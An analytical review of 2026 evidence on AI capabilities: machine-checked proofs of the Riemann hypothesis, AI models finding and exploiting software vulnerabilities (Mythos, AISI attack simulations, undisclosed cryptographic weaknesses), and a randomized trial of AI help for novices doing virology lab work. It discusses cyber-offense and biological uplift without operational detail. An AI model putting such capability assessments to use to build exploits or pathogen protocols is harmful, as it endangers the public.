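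The mathematician Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that experts normally need months to check a proof of this importance. On the day of the Riemann announcement, another mathematician responded by publishing a 940-page proof written without AI, a year earlier than planned. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had already been reading this proof for months. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

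Alpöge's proof was far longer, but nobody had to read it to know whether it was valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people ran the code without errors and got the same output file.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement.
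- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published these criteria eight days before the proof appeared, so nobody could have chosen them to suit it. Skeptics did not have to trust Anthropic, and its rivals could run the same programs. Alpöge could give away the whole demonstration, while the Wright brothers could offer only witnesses or a flight, and they were reluctant to fly in front of people who might copy the machine.

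A computer check of a proof can't show that the result is new; only a search of old papers can. A check would not have exposed the October 2025 claim, because the solutions GPT-5 found could all have been correct and Weil would still have been wrong to call the problems unsolved. The same was true of Problem 333. A check also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is right. According to a paper Torres describes, the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, but someone who studies the written argument can't rely on the computer check to show that the argument is correct.

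Checking a proof doesn't make it understandable, either. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that this isn't a proof because a proof has to be intelligible to people. Their point about what mathematicians want from a proof is reasonable, and similar to the one the Fields medalists made. But they disagree about what to call the result and how much to value it, and the hypothesis is true either way.

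### How many problems, out of how many

Announcements of solved problems, like lists of vindicated inventors, are a biased sample unless someone also reports the failures. In three cases, the developers reported how many problems their systems had tried.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Problems tried | New solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 (0.6%) |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
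| October | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372, some partial (9%) |

The first two rows are Erdős problems. In January DeepMind's system also found old solutions to nine problems, more than twice as many as it solved itself. The October problems came from most areas of mathematics and were generally considered more important, so the table probably understates how much the systems improved. OpenAI counted only 63% of its 372 results as full solutions, which would lower its rate to about 6%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. consider normal for research mathematics.

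These rates depend on which problems a company chooses to try. Counting solutions to problems on a list that someone else made avoids this. In August the evaluation group METR had looked at how often problems on existing lists, such as the Millennium problems, were solved. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that mathematics had probably sped up but that the change was hard to measure.

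By December, AI's progress on open problems was much easier to see. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then checked which had been solved by AI or by people with heavy AI help. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Mentions are a rough measure of a problem's importance, but AI companies could not have influenced the ranking by choosing which results to announce.

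In the same count, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of what people had solved over the previous decade. These figures don't support a common reservation about the unit distance result, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

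## AI that finds software vulnerabilities, 2024 to 2026

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to crash a program, steal data or take over a computer, and an *exploit* is a working attack that uses one. In 2024 a language model exploited a few published vulnerabilities, and by 2026 models were finding thousands that nobody knew about. A company whose model finds vulnerabilities has to keep most of its evidence secret until someone fixes them, so outsiders have much less evidence to judge than they had for OpenAI's and Anthropic's mathematical proofs, which could be published without harming anyone.

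### Fifteen published flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) tested ten language models on 15 published vulnerabilities in open-source software. The University of Illinois team set up private copies of the affected programs and gave each model a terminal, web search and the official description of each flaw.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries, while the other nine models exploited none. GPT-4 succeeded on 40% of single tries, which is consistent with the five-try result, since a 40% success rate gives a 92% chance of at least one success in five tries (1 − 0.6^5). Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw. The team estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 in computing, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time.

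About ten days later, a security specialist published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). Rohlf had found public exploits, most only a few lines long, for 11 of the flaws. GPT-4 could have found these exploits with its web search and copied them. The team had withheld its prompts, code and outputs for safety reasons, so nobody else could check whether it had.

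Rohlf was right that the experiment couldn't distinguish copying from invention, though repeating it without web search would have. He also called it a "false narrative" that AI models are dangerous for security and need controls. He limited this claim to the models of the day, and it was defensible for them, since GPT-4 had found and exploited only one flaw by itself. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* made a similar argument. Neither judgment was a good guide to what models would do two years later.

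### One new flaw in SQLite

The next demonstration avoided the problem of copying, because nobody had published the flaw. Google Project Zero (2024), a team of security researchers, had worked with Google DeepMind to build an AI agent called Big Sleep. They gave it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related mistakes still in the code. It found one that an attacker could probably have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, in October 2024, before it reached an official release.

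The usual automated way to find such flaws is *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for a crash. Two existing fuzzing setups had missed this flaw because one left out the affected part of SQLite and the other used an older version of it. Google's team then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time and didn't find the flaw either.

Google's Big Sleep team reported one success but not the number of failures, so readers could not work out a success rate. The team also called the results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer designed for the program being tested would probably do at least as well. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* told readers in its headline not to expect game-changing tools soon. That was a fair conclusion to draw from a single flaw and Google's own caveats, but it held for only about 15 months.

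A sign of progress came in between, in 2025, when Big Sleep used intelligence about attackers to find another SQLite flaw, as Google's *A summer of security* describes. This one was critical, and until then only attackers had known about it.

### Hundreds, then thousands

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the model had already found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. It had ordinary analysis tools but no special instructions, and people had checked every flaw. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic rated all of them high-severity.

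Readers' reactions depended on how close they were to the work. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), saw people on a popular programmers' forum laugh off the report as an advertisement. The vulnerability researchers he talked to took it seriously. One commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) complained that Anthropic had described only three of the hundreds of flaws, and that one of the three might not be exploitable. The complaint was reasonable, because three examples chosen by the seller are a poor sample of 500.

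A month later there was a better sample, because an outside organization, Mozilla, judged the findings. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which Opus 4.6 examined Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. The researchers sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high-severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

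The model was far worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them. In several hundred attempts it produced two working exploits, and both worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections. Ben Asher and colleagues said this gap gave defenders an advantage but was unlikely to last very long.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model publicly. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier test on Firefox, and Mythos produced 181 working exploits. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos took complete control ten times, which Opus 4.6 had never done. Mythos had also found thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic rated as serious, including some in every major operating system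 and browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

The March prediction was correct, but it may not have been much of a forecast, because several of the people who made it could already have seen early results from Mythos. They also worked on the April report, which covered about a month of testing.

Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the new flaws by April, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few. For some of the others, they published a digital fingerprint of each secret report so that they could later prove they had it at the time. But a fingerprint can't show that a flaw is serious, so readers still had to take most of the claims on trust.

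### Three readings of Mythos

Anthropic saw a sharp jump and called it a "watershed moment for security." Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws before other people had similar models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that the company was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if such a tool spread, every criminal and terrorist organization would be able to hack major infrastructure.

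Others, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, saw a trend continuing. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he points out that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of software flaws in 2024 (he mistakenly credits the study to IBM) and that Opus 4.6 had found 500 new ones in February. He calls Mythos's score of 83.1% on a well-known benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, solid incremental progress. He suggests that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks.

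Newport also relied on a test in which Aisle, a security company, showed eight small, cheap models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had publicized. All eight recognized the flaw. But Aisle had given them the relevant code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs. Aisle acknowledged that its results were an upper limit on what the small models could do without such help. Newport listed a similar claim by the head of another AI company as separate support, but one of his readers pointed out that it referred to the same experiment.

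Security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which view was right. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they wrote that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without learning how often the model had flagged sound code. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also produce convincing but false reports of flaws in correct code. If a model produced thousands of false warnings, skilled people would still have to sort through them.

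The one relevant figure Anthropic had published came from outside contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them. Anthropic had screened the reports before the contractors saw them, so the figure indicated that the reports reaching software makers were probably good, but it didn't measure how many bad ones the screening had removed.

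### An independent test

Governments wanted someone other than Anthropic to check the claims, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was well placed to do so because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could conclude only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems.

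How big the improvement looks depends on the measurement.

| Measurement | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark cited by Newport | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks in AISI's ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test | 2 | 181 |

The first two rows look like a trend, and the last one looks like a jump. A benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, so the first row would have understated even a huge improvement. The Firefox test had no such limit nearby. An attack also works only if every step does, so a moderate gain in reliability at each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Some skeptics pointed out that the Firefox test lacked some protections, which limits what it implies about ordinary browsers. But both models had the same advantage, so the comparison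 between them is fair.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the two versions could easily have been equally good at it. In three of ten attempts, the newer one also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack three times. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both companies' models were far above AISI's earlier trend.

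### The view in May

Even so, many security professionals were unimpressed. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (May 20, 2026), the head of one software security firm called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle "for months if not years," and that checking and fixing them was the hard part. A former FBI official added that most attackers still didn't use AI and were doing well without it.

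Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, reached the same conclusion from his own results, writing on May 11 that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing." Mythos had found one minor vulnerability in curl and about twenty ordinary bugs. Other AI tools had already examined the code and led to more fixes.

These people had direct experience, and they were probably right that Mythos was not much better than earlier tools at finding flaws in well-examined code. The lack of a hacking crisis is much weaker evidence. Friedman warned about what would happen if criminals got such a model, and in May they didn't have one, so people should have expected a quiet month whether or not they believed him.

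On the day Stenberg published his verdict, Google announced that a major cybercrime group had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. Google described this as the first such case.

### Patch counts and false warnings

In April, a commenter on Schneier and Lie's essay wrote that he saw no flood of critical flaws getting fixed, and so no evidence for the claims about Mythos. This was a good test, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on June 11, shows a large increase. At 21 organizations, the number of published vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

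It is unclear from the count how much of this was due to a better model. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. An experiment that gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos the same budget and the same unexamined code would separate the two explanations.

The evidence was clearer for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because early comparisons used an older version of Mythos and benchmarks on which both models scored near the top.

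Schneier and Lie's question about false warnings was partly answered in November, when curl joined a service through which Anthropic scans important open-source programs. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* publishes the curl developers' verdicts on all 45 reported vulnerabilities. Five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described.

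| Scan | Reports | Real defects | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox, early 2026 | 112 | 112 | 22 |
| Anthropic's service on curl, November 2026 | 45 | 41 | 5 |

Only 9% of the warnings about curl pointed to no real mistake in the code, but 89% did not identify a security vulnerability, so the reports greatly exaggerated how many of the mistakes mattered for security. Curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, which slightly lowers the number that qualified. Anthropic hadn't told Stenberg which model it used, so the result isn't a measurement of Mythos. It does support the professionals who said in May that sorting and fixing bugs would be the bottleneck, because eleven of the bugs were still waiting when Stenberg wrote.

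The claim of a sharp jump was the best supported, as long as it refers to building exploits. Newport's view was better supported for finding flaws, which earlier models already did well, but AISI's and Epoch AI's comparisons contradicted his suggestion that Mythos was just a tuned Opus 4.6. Schneier and Lie were right to withhold judgment in April, and within two months there was enough independent evidence to form one. People who saw only a trend had less reason to relax than they thought, because if Mythos was seven months early, ordinary progress would have produced a similar model by about November.

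How much harm followed is harder to establish, because counts of fixed flaws and test scores don't measure attacks. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw and exploit it against anyone who hasn't updated. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. On June 8 Anthropic reported that Mythos had, on its own, built working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws that Firefox had recently fixed. This is good evidence that users have less time to update than they used to, but it doesn't show that criminals were already exploiting flaws faster. There is still less evidence for the predicted wave of attacks than for the jump in ability.

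### How governments responded

Governments reacted to Mythos within weeks, whereas the US Army took three years after the Wright brothers' first letter to sign a contract with them. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. US agencies disagreed about how to treat Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, while other parts of the government were asking for access to Mythos.

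In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, in addition to the thresholds AI companies set for themselves. The order says it does not create a licensing system. But on June 12, three days after Anthropic released a slightly stronger model, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

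A 19-day withdrawal is a fairly modest precaution if officials have a specific concern to investigate, and the evidence available in June justified some concern about exploits. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this withdrawal made sense. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so the public couldn't see what officials had tested or what result would make them block a model.

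### The cryptography statement

By December the governments knew about a demonstration that the public could not examine. On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Officials said there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised urgent action.

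Neither agency identified a broken method, and people online began to guess. Some feared that the encryption protecting banks and much of the internet would fail within days or weeks. Confusion with separate, earlier papers from Anthropic made the fear worse. Those papers described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods, which appeared to be the ones the NSA was telling people to adopt.

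In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the US government. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's papers. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give exact dates. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that they also did not say whether the findings only weaken the methods or break them completely.

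There are good reasons to believe the discovery is real. Two competitors reported it together, and The Record reported that the British agency had confirmed that it was new and valid and affected methods in use today. Both companies also moved up their switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change that they would be unlikely to make just for appearances. The severity of the weaknesses is much less certain. The Financial Times reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but the main assurance that the public is safe comes from the companies and governments that are keeping the details secret.

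Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for the Wright brothers, who were protecting a business. Publishing a weakness in encryption could help criminals and spies read other people's messages, and a company can't fix it with one update. But secrecy also prevents independent cryptographers from checking the claim or estimating how quickly someone else might improve on it. They can still judge the advice to switch to the new standards sooner, which doesn't depend much on what they would find, because organizations were already planning to switch.

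## AI help for novices in the biology laboratory, 2024 to 2026

An AI model that finds a software flaw can often exploit it from the same computer, but a person usually has to carry out a model's biology advice by hand, with living cells and tiny volumes of liquid. In 2025, AI models outscored virologists on a difficult written test, and many people feared that a chatbot could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. That summer, researchers gave beginners access to a laboratory and the best available models, and the models helped much less than most experts had predicted.

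### The virology test

The first studies found that AI helped little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two from 2024. OpenAI gave some of its 100 participants GPT-4 as well as the internet and found at most a slight improvement in their answers about creating biological threats, small enough to be due to chance. The research organization RAND had teams plan attacks with and without AI and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies assessed written work rather than laboratory skill, and used models much weaker than those of 2025.

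The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, said in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that the results made him "a little nervous" because virtually anyone could now consult an AI virology expert.

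The scores exaggerate the difference in knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues later gave the same test to beginners, and their paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), explains that each question lists several statements and that people must identify all the true ones. A single mistake therefore loses the whole question. If a question has five statements and the mistakes are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get 0.74^5, or about 22%, of the questions right. Someone who judges 85% correctly will get about 44%, so a lead of 11 percentage points on individual statements doubles the score.

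Even so, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Luca Righetti, who helped lead the laboratory trial, explains in an essay for METR that before then, AI companies had been able to cite models' below-expert scores as evidence that the risk was low. That was reasonable, since a model that can't answer such questions probably can't coach a beginner, but high scores don't show that it can coach one well.

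### Tacit skill

One reason to doubt that a good test score would translate into laboratory success was *tacit skill*, or tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) defines it as skills and insights that people find hard to write down or teach because they come from experience, context or muscle memory. Some of it is judgment that experts could put into words but usually haven't. Some is physical, like a steady hand, and some is spread among the members of a team.

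Jia and her colleagues at SecureBio think people rely too much on this barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual describes takes years. They point out that about 7,500 students a year enter a competition in engineering biological systems. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence that they can learn it alone, since students generally have someone to correct them.

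### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier experiments with AI and hands-on laboratory work had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment run by the research nonprofit Active Site. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

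The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They had to find their own procedures and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

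Of the trial's five tasks, the three core ones were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial can't reproduce by itself. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The team registered its main measure in advance, which was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

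| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

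The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The team had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Hong and colleagues later calculated its *statistical power*, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size, using the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect.

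### Signs of a small benefit

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its lead came closest to statistical significance in growing cells. If AI had made no difference, a lead at least that large would have occurred about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group, a lead large enough that it would have occurred by chance 2.5% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But the team compared the groups on several tasks and in several ways, so one result like this could easily be luck.

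Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people can put their group ahead at many steps.

A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect was positive. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Overall, the results suggest that AI probably helped a little, mostly with starting the tasks and getting through the early steps.

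Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks.

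| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The trial could not reliably detect small effects, but it provides strong evidence against the typical forecast. If each person in the AI group had had a 27% chance of finishing, the probability that four or fewer of the 77 would finish would have been about one in a million.

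Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated the beginners. Their median forecast for beginners without AI was more than four times the actual rate. They expected AI to raise the rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters' medians implied that AI would double it. Virologists who have done these tasks for years may have forgotten how hard they are to learn alone. The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, though the groups' order stayed the same in more than three quarters of random resamples of the data.

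The superforecasters' success here doesn't show that they understood AI better than the experts. They had also given lower forecasts for AI than the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and were less accurate as a result.

The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, killing at least 100,000 people or doing $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change is reasonable, because such an outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or a trained biologist, and the trial covered neither. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, their median estimate rose to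 0.7%.

### Large gains on screen

Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped beginners far more when they worked only at a computer. They tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, using some of the same models as the laboratory trial, including o3. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to about 17% with AI as well. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high.

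On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. Beginners with AI also beat experts on two of the other three question sets that experts had taken. The comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was small, and ten people answered most of the written questions, but the gap between beginners with and without AI was too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

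In one set of problems, AI gave no advantage. Participants with AI scored 53%, and those without it scored 58%. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject, so there was less for AI to find. This suggests that much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from locating and explaining information. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set and some models refused to answer.

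The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and beginners using them scored 25%. The beginners missed out on some of the models' ability before any laboratory work began, because they asked poor questions or didn't know which answers to trust. Participants in the laboratory trial also didn't get all the help they could have. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells or equipment.

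### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The trial's results don't fit well with the plausible explanation that people could do so much better on screen than in the laboratory because laboratory work takes tacit skill. Researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it, and AI seemed to help most there. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which begins with planning that a person can do entirely on a computer.

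In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 people originally counted as requesting the right materials for the DNA task had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which had made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

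| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The models had often given wrong advice about these choices. Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% success rate implied by the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 people failed even with a workable plan, but Rodriguez and colleagues make a good case that it was not the only obstacle.

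The virology test could not have revealed this weakness because experts had written its questions in technical language and included the relevant details. In the laboratory, a beginner had to notice a problem, describe it and recognize a bad answer. The models could answer the experts' questions, but people overrated this ability as a guide to how well beginners would do with the same models.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

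Some critics think the trial tested the wrong people. Someone with a biology degree can ask a precise question and recognize a bad answer, so AI may help that person sooner and more than it helps a beginner. If so, a trial with beginners would give a late warning. Past attackers have included people with graduate training in science, such as some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

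Chan and colleagues agree that people with basic university training may gain more than beginners. They expect specialists, who already have the basic skills, to gain mainly speed and help with troubleshooting. They want future studies to report results separately for each level of expertise. Nobody seems to have published a trial measuring how much AI helps experienced biologists with physical laboratory work.

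Beginners are also worth studying because they vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a small chance of success for each one could add up to a larger risk. They are easier to study as well. Righetti points out in his METR essay that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that studying dangerous research requires closer oversight. He says the trial directly tested only the danger that AI would let beginners do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. The critics' objection therefore limits what the result implies about overall biological risk, but it doesn't make the result wrong.

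The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a ready-made laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, whereas a determined attacker could take longer and practice more. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most.

### Newer models

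The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Four new models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. Righetti recommends running such trials about every six months, with simpler tests of each new model in between. He puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

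No newer randomized trial of beginners in a physical laboratory seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the evidence about current models is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but how much more is uncertain, because beginners would still have to do the practical work themselves.

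Automation could reduce the need for practical skill as machines become able to do more laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions from an OpenAI model. A beginner would still need access to the machines.

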